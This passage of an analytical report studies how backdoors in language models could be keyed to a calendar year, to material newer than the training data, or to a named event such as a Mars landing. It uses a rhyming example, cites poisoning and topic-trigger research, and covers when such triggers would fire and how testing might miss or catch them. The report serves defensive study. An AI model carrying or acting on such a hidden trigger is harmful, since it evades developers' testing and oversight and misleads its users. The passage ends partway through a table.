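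Real services would probably mix the two cases. A company might offer the first model through an app that supplies the date and an API that does not. On 1 January 2035 the model would start to rhyme in the app but not through the API, and engineers might reasonably look for the fault in the app.

It is uncertain whether a backdoor would respond to an assumed year. The two kinds of year can also disagree within one model, as the eight shifted versions show. A model without a date in its system prompt may find one elsewhere, such as in an email, a file name or a search result. These dates would raise the signal share above zero, but probably not as much as a date in the system prompt of every request would. Models seem to be worse at inferring the year from a named event.

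### Testing a model with future years

Defenders can test for a 2035 trigger before 2035 by putting a future date where the real one would normally go, giving the model ordinary tasks, and seeing whether its behaviour changes. There are few enough years to try them all. Running 300 tasks for each of the next 40 years would take 12,000 requests, a modest number for an automated test. Matsuoka warns that exhaustive testing is especially difficult for triggers that depend on things like a particular software tool or the course of a long conversation, because there are so many combinations. Matsuoka does not single out calendar years in this warning.

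Routine evaluations are unlikely to cover future years by accident. Zahran and colleagues checked eleven widely used packages and leaderboards for testing models and found that none fixed the date by default. If the template takes the date from the clock, such a test runs with the current date.

A tester also needs a baseline, because changing the date affects even models with no known backdoor. In six open models, switching between two dates in the 2024 to 2026 range changed a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse. Moving the date by just one day changed 4.3%. These changes mostly cancelled out, so accuracy moved by a median of 2.3 percentage points. The wording changed much more often, in 38% to 81% of answers depending on the model.

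Differences can be larger when more dates are tested. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine open models with dates throughout 2024 and found that scores on the best and worst dates differed by up to 6 points on multiple-choice questions and 14 points on mathematics problems. No date consistently raised or lowered scores across models. Two models' multiple-choice scores moved in the same direction on 51% of dates, about as often as chance would predict, so each model needs its own baseline.

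Safety behaviour can also change with the date when there is no backdoor. Zahran and colleagues collected 786 prompts that got past the safety training of Llama 3.2 3B with one stated date. With eight other plausible dates, between 15% and 32% of them failed to get past it. The same model refused 6% of a set of harmless requests with its baseline date, but 18% to 22% with some dates in the distant past or future. A suspicious result would have to stand out from this variation. For example, a model might behave normally for every year up to 2034, then use rhyme in most of its answers when the year is 2035.

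Outsiders may find it hard to run the test properly on a commercial model. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complained that the real date OpenAI inserted conflicted with the date in a test. The conflict confused some models but not others. An outsider who states that it is 2035 may therefore be testing how a model resolves two conflicting dates. The company that runs the model can remove the real date, and anyone with a downloaded copy can edit the template.

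If the model behaves normally throughout, the tester should first check whether it treated the stated date as current. Asking it for the year helps but isn't enough, because a model can answer correctly without the date affecting all of its behaviour. OLMo2-1B, for example, could correctly give the year as 2041 while still using verb tenses that fit 2024. The tester should also write the date in the same format and position as the real service does, since models may process other formats differently.

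The backdoor might also require something besides the year, such as a particular kind of task or access to a software tool. A test of general-knowledge questions could then miss a backdoor that affects only programming. And if the hidden behaviour is less obvious than rhyming, the tester might not notice it when it appears.

Detecting a backdoor that fires only occasionally takes many tests for each year. If it fires in 1% of requests that contain the trigger, independently each time, the chance that it never fires in 300 such requests is 0.99^300, or about 5%. With 50 requests, the chance is about 61%. These figures assume that the test requests resemble the ones that set off the backdoor and that the tester would recognise the behaviour. A developer who trains the model further would have to repeat the tests, because the results apply only to the version tested.

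## Triggers keyed to anything newer than the training data

A post-cutoff-novelty trigger responds to anything newer than the model's training data, so the same headline can activate a backdoor in one model and not in another. If two models have the rhyming backdoor, a news report on the US presidential election of November 2024 would make the one with data up to December 2023 rhyme, while the one with data up to December 2025 would answer in ordinary prose.

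In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for facts that models had not yet learned, and the number they found varied widely by model. They prepared 11,888 questions about facts that editors had added to Wikipedia in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. For each of eight models, they kept a question only if the fact dated from after the model's stated cutoff and the model answered wrongly without documents to consult. This left 43% of the questions for GPT-4o (stated cutoff September 2023) but only 8% for GPT-5.5 (stated cutoff December 2025). The share of questions from after each cutoff may be higher, because they dropped those that the model could answer anyway.

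One question is when Ruud van Nistelrooy took over as interim manager of Manchester United. He did so in October 2024, after the stated training cutoffs of five of the eight models.

### Why onset follows release

Suppose a developer stops collecting text on 31 March and releases the model on 31 July. Anything published from 1 April onwards is new to the model, so text that meets the trigger condition exists almost at once. But nobody outside the company can use the model until 31 July. On that day a user can paste in an article from the previous four months, so the backdoor can start activating on the release date.

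A model's onset is its release date or the first day on which ordinary use could supply the trigger, whichever is later. For the calendar-year trigger, that first day is 1 January 2035 for every model. For a novelty trigger, it falls just after the model's training data ends, and release normally comes later. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call the release date a strict upper bound on the cutoff, because most developers do not change a model's weights after release. They also found that the gap between cutoff and release was shrinking, but even a gap of a few days would leave the onset at release.

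Recent models have had longer gaps than that. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used financial questions to measure where the knowledge of ten models ends, and found a boundary in nine. All nine were released one to ten months after it.

If all ten models had this trigger, their onsets would be spread across their release dates, from 15 October 2025 to 17 October 2026, though nothing suggests that any of them has a backdoor. No seven-day period included more than two releases, so synchrony would be 20%. Overlap would be complete if all ten were still in use on 17 October 2026.

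The number of affected models that could activate at once grows until developers retire them as fast as they release them. If developers released two affected models a month and kept each in service for 18 months, that number would level off at 36. Downloadable models could raise it further. A backdoor keyed to novelty also never expires, unlike one keyed to the year 2035, and it would become active again in every new generation of models that learned it.

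The firing share would probably rise gradually, because more of what people discuss is new to a model as it ages. Suppose that the share of requests that contain newer material rises by one percentage point each month after the training data ends. For a model released after four months, newer material would appear in 4% of requests at release and 16% a year later. If the model had the backdoor and handled 10% of all requests throughout, its contribution to the firing share would grow from 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points.

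Some services would supply the trigger much more often. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude app mentioned the US presidential inauguration of 20 January 2025, although the model's training cutoff was November 2024. Every conversation in that app would then have contained a fact newer than the cutoff. A web search tool can also add recent articles to a request even when the user doesn't mention the news.

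### Tests before release

The developer can meet the trigger condition before any customer does by testing the model on material newer than its training data, such as that week's newspaper. A test built only from older material would miss the backdoor, however many questions it contained.

Researchers already build tests from new material, though their aim is to stop models from recalling the answers. In *RE-SEARCH*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether six models could work out the main ideas of 200 research papers by asking yes-or-no questions. All the papers appeared after 31 August 2025, and the latest training cutoff among the models was August 2025. A test like this might reveal a novelty backdoor by accident if the hidden behaviour were as obvious as rhyming.

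A novelty backdoor in a current model could already fire, so the lack of public cases is stronger evidence against such backdoors than against ones set for 2035. If a widely used model had a novelty backdoor with a conspicuous effect, users would probably have noticed by now.

### Whether a model has a sharp boundary

Poisoned text can name a calendar year, but it cannot include examples newer than the training data, because any example a developer adds becomes part of that data. A model would therefore have to learn some general difference between material it was trained on and material it was not. This might be easier if its knowledge stopped abruptly on one date.

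In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) looked for such dates by asking models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. They chose questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, such as who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Another language model marked each answer from 0 to 2 by comparing it with a reference answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its marks agreed closely with two human markers' marks.

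The researchers then ordered the scores by event date and ran a changepoint algorithm, which divides a series into stretches with different averages, adding a division only if it improves the fit enough. A large drop in the average suggests that the model's training data ends, or becomes much thinner, around that date.

Some models had close to a single cutoff. Grok 4 averaged 1.67 for events up to November 2024, xAI's stated cutoff, and its score then fell in two steps about six weeks apart. Claude Sonnet 4's score also dropped twice, but almost two years apart. It averaged 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. The second drop fits Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first might mark the end of the model's initial training, with only selected newer material added later.

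For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, they found one drop, from 0.72 to 0.19, in September 2023. They give its stated cutoff as July 2024 and Gao and colleagues give June 2024, so the measured boundary is nine or ten months earlier. When asked for its cutoff, the model output September 2021. A report from early 2024 therefore falls before OpenAI's stated cutoff but after both the measured boundary and the date the model output.

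These boundaries describe how well models answer, which is only indirect evidence of what is in their training data. A model that refuses to answer gets a low score even if it could have answered correctly. The algorithm also looks for sudden changes, so a slow decline might appear as one or two steps.

Li and colleagues allowed for a slow decline in accuracy. They used 9,000 four-option questions about Chinese and US markets, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fitted each model's monthly accuracy with a high level, then a straight slope, then a low level, and placed the boundary at the first month on the low level.

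| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured boundary | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | October 2025 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | None found | April 2025 | February 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |

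Claude Haiku 5.5's measured knowledge boundary matches its stated cutoff, but its accuracy had started to fall eight months earlier, in October 2025. The boundary also varied by subject: March 2026 for the movements of whole markets, June for industries and supply chains, and August for economic policy. Li and colleagues detected no decline in accuracy on the prices of individual assets. GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge extended to June 2026 on questions in Chinese about China, but only to March on questions in English about the United States.

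The measured boundary can also change with the task. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave models a date and asked how the market had moved, 20 times for each month, to see when they stopped giving a consistent answer. This worked for twelve models, whose boundaries ranged from December 2023 to October 2025. Seven of the models had an official cutoff, and in five of those the measured boundary was three to eight months earlier. The boundary for Claude Haiku 4.5 was October 2024, four months earlier than Li and colleagues found for the same model.

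Facts that change over time, such as who holds an office, do not mark a sharp boundary between what a model knows and what is new to it either. When van Adrichem and colleagues asked the OLMo2 models about 18 such facts, some answers were current as of the model's training cutoff, while others were years behind it.

A blurred boundary hardly affects the onset, because all the measured boundaries in the table fall before release. It mainly affects which requests activate the backdoor. A backdoor in Claude Sonnet 4, if it had one, might activate on events from 2023, where the model's knowledge is patchy, or only on events from 2025. Two models with the same stated cutoff could have backdoors that activate on different articles.

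It also makes testing harder. Jia shows that testing several models on the same recent months can go wrong, because some of those months may not be new to every model. One model seemed able to work out the dates of 69% of a set of economic snapshots from after a common cutoff, but more than half of the months in that set were inside the model's measured memory. On the months that were new to it, the figure was 38%, although that rests on only eight answers. Testers who want to be sure of meeting the trigger condition should use material from after the model's release.

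### Whether models recognise what they do not know

A model might respond to new material if it could tell that the material was new to it. One way to investigate this is to compare what models say they know with how they answer questions. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. The facts cover economic statistics, share prices and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions.

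Each model first chose the correct value from a short list. In a separate question, it chose both a value and a statement that it knew the answer or was guessing. To measure knowledge, the researchers used 1,340 of the facts, leaving out numbers that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Random guessing would get about 27% of these facts right.

GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly, but it reported knowing only 38% of the full set. It also correctly answered 61% of the facts it reported not knowing. In one case, it reported not knowing Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then picked the correct figure of $55.51.

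For a novelty trigger, the most useful result is how often each model said it did not know a fact from before or after its measured boundary:

| Model | Facts from before the boundary | Facts from after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 78% |

GPT-5 denied knowing every fact that was new to it and almost half of the older ones. If one request in five concerned a new fact and a backdoor fired whenever the model denied knowledge, then at GPT-5's rates it would fire on about 57% of requests instead of only the 20% about new facts. Roughly two-thirds of the requests that triggered it would concern older facts, so a test with old material could find it.

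These rates probably do not carry over to ordinary news, because exact share prices are unusually hard to be sure about. GPT-5 classed only 5% of them as known, although it answered 59% correctly. A model may be much more confident about who won an election.

Models can also claim knowledge they lack. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it kept claiming to know later facts for another seven quarters. A backdoor that depended on those claims might not activate for events from that period, even though the model knew little about them.

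Instructions can change whether a model claims to know about an event without changing what it knows. Qian and colleagues told models to answer as if it were the last day of the month before each fact. GPT-5's claims to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B also made far fewer claims, with no real change in accuracy, but DeepSeek-V3.2 made more claims. A past date in the prompt might therefore switch on a backdoor that depended on a model's claims, but probably not one that depended on its stored knowledge.

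Newer models show a similar mismatch. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 1,800 questions about January to September 2026. When it had to choose one of four options, it was right 54% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing. When it could also choose "don't know", it did so for 96% of the questions and answered 98% of the rest correctly.

This evidence does not establish what a trained trigger could use, because a model may contain a better signal than its claims suggest. Those claims are outputs that developers influence in post-training, for example by teaching a model to decline questions about recent events.

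*Fresh in memory* (2025) offers some evidence for this. Its models learned about different people and other entities in successive stages of training. Simple classifiers could then tell from a model's internal activity whether an entity came from an early or a late stage, with over 90% accuracy. The signal was still present after 30 further passes through a mixture of all the data. However, when the same entities appeared in both stages, the classifiers were only about 60% accurate at telling which stage had contained a particular question. Both tests concern the order in which a model saw things, so they do not show that it can distinguish things it has seen from things it has never seen.

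A signal inside a model also does not necessarily affect what the model does. Jia tested whether adding the date to a set of economic figures made models more pessimistic about months of crisis than about calm ones. All six models from 2026 showed this effect. Llama 3.1 70B did not, although it could recall market movements up to its stated cutoff. Training on poisoned text might link such a signal to a hidden behaviour, but these experiments did not test that.

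### Old facts that look new

An unpublished company report from 2015 predates every current model's training cutoff, so it does not meet the trigger condition. But it may be as unfamiliar to a model as this morning's news. If the model had learned to rhyme in response to unfamiliar facts, it would rhyme in response to the report too.

Public facts can cause the same confusion if few people wrote about them. *KoAGE* (2026) tests whether models understand recently coined Korean words. Among words that existed at a model's cutoff, accuracy rose with how often a word appeared in a large text collection. After controlling for that frequency, accuracy also rose by 3.5 percentage points for each year the word had been in use. A rare word coined in the last months before the cutoff may therefore look much like one coined afterwards.

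A model can also infer some facts that are newer than its training data. It may work out the meaning of a new word from its parts, or correctly expect an annual festival to fall on its usual date. Pęzik and colleagues removed questions about such predictable events from their test because the answers don't show what a model has learned. A backdoor triggered by unfamiliarity might not fire when a user mentioned one of these events.

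One of the two errors raises the firing share and the other lowers it, but both leave the onset at release, when months of unpredictable news are already available. If unfamiliar old documents could set off the backdoor, the developer would also have another way to find it, by testing the model on private records from before the cutoff. That test would not set off a backdoor that accurately tracked the end of the training data.

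### Models with continually updated training

The argument that onset follows release assumes that the training data stops growing. Some developers keep training a model after release, as xAI says it does with Grok 4.5. If a developer updates a model on the first day of every month with text up to the start of the previous month, an article from 10 May is new to the 1 June version, but the 1 July version was trained on it. Articles published in June can then serve as triggers instead.

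As long as training lags behind events, the model always has something new to encounter. It stays eligible from its first release, and each update need not count as another onset. But the amount of new material stays small. If each month of delay again adds one percentage point to the signal share, this model would move between about 1% and 2%, while a model with fixed training data climbed from 4% to 16% in its first year. Training would have to cover events almost immediately to remove the trigger altogether.

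A search tool lets a model give current answers but does not make its training data any newer, and the articles the tool finds can activate the backdoor.

Updating a model on clean text might also weaken the backdoor, as it did in the experiment with Pythia, while updating on newly collected poisoned text could plant it in a model that millions of people already use. That model would have been eligible since its release, so the firing share could jump without any new onset. If several developers added the same poisoned text in the same week, even a trigger with low synchrony could suddenly start firing in many models.

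Outsiders may not notice such an update, so they may not know when to repeat their tests. Li and colleagues warn that a company can change a model without changing its name, so they recorded the dates of their tests. Qian and colleagues left one model out of their study because they could not verify which version they were getting.

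## Triggers keyed to a specific reported event

A named-event trigger responds to reports of one specific event, such as the first crewed landing on Mars in the rhyming example. The date of the landing wouldn't depend on a model's training data, so this trigger would have the same starting point in every model, unlike a novelty trigger.

The poisoned text has to exist before developers train the affected models. To reach models that are already in service when an event happens, it must identify that event in advance. An attacker can name the year 2035 decades ahead, but many events have no name until they occur. Van Adrichem and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to test what models know about future events. They could not write test phrases about the distant future because the facts they needed did not exist yet.

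### Scheduled events

A scheduled event works much like a date as a trigger. Elections and Olympic Games have names years before they take place. If a backdoor responded to reports that the 2028 Summer Olympics in Los Angeles had opened, it could activate within hours in every affected model in service that day.

A reported event is a less certain signal than a calendar year because it may be delayed or never happen. The 2020 Tokyo Olympics took place in 2021, so a trigger keyed to the year 2020 would have activated on time, but one keyed to the opening ceremony would have activated about a year late. If the organisers had cancelled the Games, the ceremony trigger would never have activated. People usually know the date of an election in advance but not the result, so a trigger that depended on a particular winner might never activate.

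Scheduled events also attract coverage long before they happen. A model would have to distinguish an article about preparations for the Los Angeles Olympics from a report of the opening ceremony. If it could not, the backdoor would in practice start activating as soon as the model was released.

Even a precise description of one event can later fit another. Van Adrichem and colleagues list the same phrase about the US presidential election campaign won by Trump twice, once for 2016 and once for 2024. In 2017, the phrase would have referred only to the 2016 campaign.

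### Unscheduled events

Nobody can predict which earthquake will be next year's worst, so text written beforehand can only describe a kind of event, such as a large earthquake near a major city. Other earthquakes will fit the same description.

A broad description will probably match some event, but not necessarily the intended one. If matching events occur at random about once a year, the chance of at least one in any given year is 63%. If the description is so narrow that an event matches it only once every 20 years on average, the chance falls to about 5%, and most models would be retired before anything matched.

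A trigger keyed to a type of event can also match past events. A backdoor that responded to any large earthquake would respond to questions about the 2010 Haiti earthquake, which users can ask on the day a model is released. The date the backdoor first activated would then depend on the model's release date, as it does with a novelty trigger, and the next earthquake would only increase the number of requests that contain the trigger.

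The Mars landing is a special case. It has no fixed date, but only one landing can be the first.

### Events already past when a model is trained

Poisoned text can stay in circulation after the event it describes. Models trained later may still learn the backdoor, but their onset is their release date because reports of the event already exist. Suppose the Mars landing takes place on 10 May 2034:

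| Model | Onset | Could tests with real news reports reveal the backdoor before release? |
|---|---|---|
| In service from 2032 to March 2034 | Never | No |
| In service from 2033 to 2035 | 10 May 2034 | No |
| Training data to March 2034, released in July 2034 | July 2034 | Yes, if they include news from after 10 May |
| Training data to 2035, released in 2036 | 2036 | Yes |

Only one of the four models has its onset in the week of the landing, so the synchrony is 25%. The other two that become eligible are easier to catch, because their developers can test them on ordinary articles about the landing. The model released in 2033 can be tested only with an invented report.

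An event can fall before one model's training cutoff and after another's. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, about 20 news events. The model reported reliable knowledge of 12 but not of the other eight, which included the 2024 Paris Olympics and the collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. These are self-reports, and models often misreport what they know.

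A model could have trained on reports of an event that happened after its stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not to guarantee that the model has seen nothing newer. The actual cutoff can be up to a few months later.

### Whether models know that an event is still to come

A backdoor meant to wait for a scheduled event would work as intended only if the model could tell that the event had happened. Besides their experiments with stated years, Van Adrichem and colleagues ran a test that named events without giving the year, which provides some evidence on how well models place events in time.

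They wrote 29 phrases about events from 2010 to 2028, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". They then checked which verb tense a model predicted next, as they had with years. They tested OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B, each before and after post-training. Both models' training data ends in December 2023, so seven of the phrases refer to later events, including the 2026 World Cup and the 2028 Olympics.

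Present and future forms did not become more likely for events near and after the cutoff, as they should have if the models had recalled when each event took place. Past forms dominated throughout, even for events still to come, and post-training strengthened the preference for them. When the prompt gave an explicit year instead, the same models did switch from past to present and future forms.

The models may not have connected the events with their years. The wording could also explain part of the result, since English sentences that begin "During the..." often describe things that are over. The seven later events also differ in how much a model could have known about them. The host of the 2028 Olympics was public long before the models' cutoff, while the release of a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 was not.

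Van Adrichem and colleagues asked models about 18 changing facts, and the answers suggest that models also confuse one instance of a recurring event with another. Before post-training, the models gave the answer current at their cutoff for 4% of prompts, a real but older answer for 81%, and a made-up answer for 15%. After post-training, they declined to answer 54% of prompts.

Neither test involved a trained trigger. A backdoor could respond to an event's name alone, without the model knowing the event's date. In that case, a poor sense of time would make early activation more likely. A model that treats the Los Angeles Olympics as already over might rhyme in response to a 2026 article about ticket sales.

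Both OLMo2 models are also small, and larger models may place events in time more accurately. A model that receives the date could also compare it with the schedule. Still, the results give little reason to assume that a backdoor would stay inactive until the right day.

### Evidence on triggers defined by topic

People can report a Mars landing in many ways, so a trigger keyed to one has to depend on what a text is about rather than its exact wording. The closest evidence comes from backdoors that respond to a topic.

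In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) compared topic triggers with word triggers in more than 1,000 evaluations, working mainly with Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. The hidden behaviour was a biased opinion about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. A topic trigger was supposed to produce the bias in response to any request about the subject, while a word trigger also required the request to contain particular words.

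Another model, GPT-5-nano, rated the negativity of the answers from 0 to 10, and the researchers divided the ratings by 10. The original Llama model scored 0.13. The table shows the average scores of models with a negative bias, grouped by how much of their additional training data was poisoned.

| Topic | Word triggers, 5% poisoned | Topic triggers, 5% poisoned | Word triggers, 100% poisoned | Topic triggers, 100% poisoned |
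|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Joe Biden | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| OpenAI | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.47 |

Topic triggers had a larger average effect than word triggers in every comparison, but the averages combine training methods that differed greatly. For topic triggers, the strongest method averaged 0.48 in its better version, while the weakest averaged 0.21, about the same as the word triggers. Das and colleagues suggest that the strongest method did well because it used better training examples. The results show that a topic can serve as a trigger, but they are weaker evidence that topics work better than words.

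The type of hidden behaviour also mattered. None of the methods made the model much more positive than the original, which was already fairly positive about all three subjects. The lowest negativity score was 0.10, only 0.03 below the original model's.

These scores are averages of how negative the answers were, not success rates. An average of 0.47 could mean that every answer was moderately negative or that about half were extremely negative. The researchers also assumed that the model's builder was malicious and could poison any amount of the data, so the results do not show how easily an outsider could plant a topic trigger through public web text. They did not test neighbouring topics, so they have no figure for false activations.

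In an older experiment, described in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) made Alpaca 7B, an early open chat model, more negative about the same three subjects. For each subject, they tested nine neighbouring topics to see whether the bias spread. The table shows the rise in the share of negative answers, in percentage points, for the trigger topic and for the neighbouring topic with the largest rise.

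| Trigger topic | Rise on that topic | Most affected neighbour | Rise on the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 66.0 | DeepMind | 5.3 |
| Joe Biden | 44.5 | Kamala Harris | 1.5 |
| Abortion | 22.0 | Euthanasia | 2.9 |

In a separate test, a backdoor meant for questions about Python added a harmless line of code to 39.6% of answers about Python and 3.0% of answers about Java.

Even these low rates could produce many false activations. Suppose a trigger for one event activated at the same rates as the OpenAI backdoor, and requests about similar events were 20 times as common as requests about the intended event. Then 100 requests about the intended event would produce about 66 activations, while the 2,000 requests about similar events would produce about 106.

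An event trigger must also distinguish a plan to land on Mars from a report of the landing, a kind of distinction that Yan and colleagues did not test. Unlike OpenAI and DeepMind, which are different subjects with different names, the plan and the report are about the same subject at different times. A model that perfectly distinguishes Mars from the Moon could still start rhyming years too early, when it reads about the plan.

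Yan and colleagues' work suggests one reason why models trained after an event might be less affected. When they mixed ordinary examples about Biden into the training data, the share of negative answers fell from 44.5% with none added to 13.0% when ordinary examples outnumbered poisoned ones by two to one. The Mars landing would get a huge amount of ordinary coverage, which could similarly weaken the backdoor in models trained after it but not in models trained before it. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers added question-and-answer examples during post-training, not news articles during pretraining.

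Defenders may be able to suppress a topic backdoor without knowing the topic. Das and colleagues tried a defence that compares the suspect model's output with that of a second, trusted model and replaces suspicious words. It brought the average negativity of every method back to 0.13 or 0.14. The defence requires running two models at once and assumes the trusted model has no backdoor, which would be unsafe if both models had learned from the same poisoned text.

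### A shared onset with uneven firing

Reports of the Mars landing would reach most countries within hours, and ordinary users could supply the trigger to every affected model still in service that day. If those included all the models being compared, the synchrony would be 100%.

How often the backdoors fired would depend on how many requests mentioned the landing. A company can put the date in every request automatically, but an event usually appears only when a user, a document or a search result brings it up. The table uses invented figures for three services whose models all have the backdoor:

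| Service | Share of all requests | Requests that mention the landing on the first day | The same a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summariser | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| General chatbot | 60% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Coding assistant | 35% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

On the first day, the backdoor fires in about 3.8% of all requests. About half of those requests go to the news summariser, which handles only one request in 20 overall. A month later, the backdoor fires in less than 0.4% of requests, although all three models are still eligible. If the trigger were a date that every request contained, the backdoor would fire in every request on both days.

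Differences between languages would make activation more uneven. A national election can dominate requests in one language and hardly appear in others. A model might also recognise an event in the language of the poisoned text but not in another, so users writing in different languages could see different behaviour from the same model on the same day.

Search tools also affect whether a model knows about an event, particularly in the first few hours. On 3 January 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about the raid, and it replied that the raid had not happened, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). That version of ChatGPT had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. Two days later, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it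 searched the web and answered correctly.

The Tow Center attributes the difference to inconsistent decisions about when to search, and notes that companies do not disclose how their systems make those decisions. On the first day, Perplexity also got the story wrong, while Claude and Google did not, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

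If all these services had carried a backdoor keyed to that event, some might have activated at once and others only when they began to search, depending on what the model had learned to respond to. The mention of the event in a user's question might be enough to activate the backdoor. A backdoor that responded only to text written as a news report would activate only once the search tool or the user supplied an article.

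A system prompt can occasionally put a news event into almost every request to an app, as the Claude app's reportedly did with the 2025 US presidential inauguration. If a company added the Mars landing to its app's system prompt, the app's signal share would rise to nearly 100%, possibly weeks after the landing. The largest jump in backdoor activations could then come from a routine system prompt update rather than the first wave of news.

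### Fiction and forecasts

A novel about the first people on Mars may contain a convincing news bulletin about the landing. This does not meet the trigger condition, because the bulletin does not report a real event, but a model that sees only one page of the novel may be unable to tell that it is fiction. If fiction could activate the backdoor, it could do so as soon as the model was released, and a student who asked for help with an essay on the novel might get a reply in verse. Science fiction about Mars is common enough that somebody would probably notice the behavior before the real landing.

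Forecasts are harder to separate from reports because both use the same names and facts. An article might describe the crew, spacecraft and landing site of a mission that is still two years away. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) gives a useful rule for grading answers that must not draw on information from after a given date. An answer may describe a later event as scheduled, planned or expected if people knew that at the time, but not as something that has already happened.

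Under this rule, "the crew will land in May" is a forecast and "the crew landed this morning" is a report. The rule comes from work on training models to respect such dates, so developers may be improving the ability that a well-timed event backdoor would need. Some cases are unclear even to people. News organisations sometimes write articles in the past tense before an event, and one that leaked early would read like a report.

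### Anniversaries and false reports

An article on the first anniversary of the Mars landing still reports that the landing happened, so it meets the trigger condition. The models in service are already eligible, so the article does not create a new onset, but it can raise the firing share again. In the earlier example, if 1% of the chatbot's requests mentioned the landing on the anniversary, the chatbot alone would add 0.6 percentage points to the firing share, more than all three services together produced a month after the landing.

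If a model had instead learned to respond only to breaking news, the anniversary article would not trigger the backdoor, nor would most requests after the first few weeks. As with calendar years, one model might learn the broad rule and another the narrow one from the same poisoned text.

A false report can activate the backdoor before the event takes place. If a hoax about a Mars landing spread widely in 2031, three years before a real landing, users would paste it into many models to ask whether it was true. A backdoor that responded to the text of the report would activate in all of them at almost the same time.

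Models differ in how well they handle false stories. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested chatbots with false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked them, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several models repeated misinformation when its staff asked about fake content and false claims, sometimes even after Full Fact had published corrections.

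A false report could activate a backdoor even if the model correctly rejected it, because the report would still be in the model's input. For example, a chatbot with a backdoor that makes it rhyme after news of a Mars landing could correctly answer that nobody has landed on Mars, but still answer in rhyme. If the backdoor activated only when the model accepted the report as true, a hoax might not activate it, but a true report might also fail if the model rejected it. Perplexity's answer about Maduro suggested that reports of his capture probably came from misinformation.

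Defenders can use invented reports too. They could show a model a made-up article about the Mars landing, give it an ordinary task and see whether it rhymes. This would work for models trained before the event, which defenders cannot test with real news. Testing 500 possible events with 300 tasks each would take 150,000 requests. A large developer could afford that, but a list of future events can never be complete, unlike a list of future years.

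## The three triggers applied to the same six models

The six models below are invented, and so are the trigger dates and the percentages applied to them. Each model enters or leaves service on the 15th of the month shown.

| Model | Training data ends | Release | End of service | Real model with similar dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | July 2025 | October 2025 | November 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
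| B | August 2025 | February 2026 | February 2027 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| C | January 2026 | June 2026 | Still live | Claude Fable 5 |
| D | May 2026 | July 2026 | Still live | Claude Opus 5 |
| E | April 2026 | September 2026 | Still live | GPT-6 Astra |
| F | October 2026 | February 2027 | Still live | None yet |

The last column shows only that the timelines are realistic. Nothing suggests that any of these real models has a backdoor. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on data up to July 2025 and retired it on 30 November 2026. It trained Claude Opus 4.6 on data up to August 2025 and will not retire it before 5 February 2027.

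Models D and E are deliberately out of order. D has newer training data but came out earlier, as is true of their real counterparts. Claude Opus 5 has a cutoff of May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, while GPT-6 Astra, which was released later, has a cutoff of 30 April. Real releases can also take longer than a day. OpenAI first offered Astra to a limited group of organisations, with wider access due over the following days, according to LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI* (2026).

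Suppose that all six models have learned to answer in rhyme, and compare three versions of the trigger:

- The date trigger is "2027 or later".
- The event trigger is a report of the first crewed landing on Mars, which in this example takes place on 1 January 2027.
- The novelty trigger is anything newer than the model's own training data.

### Onsets

The dates alone determine when each model becomes eligible, provided that every model receives the current date.

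| Model | Date trigger | Event trigger | Novelty trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Never | Never | 15 October 2025 |
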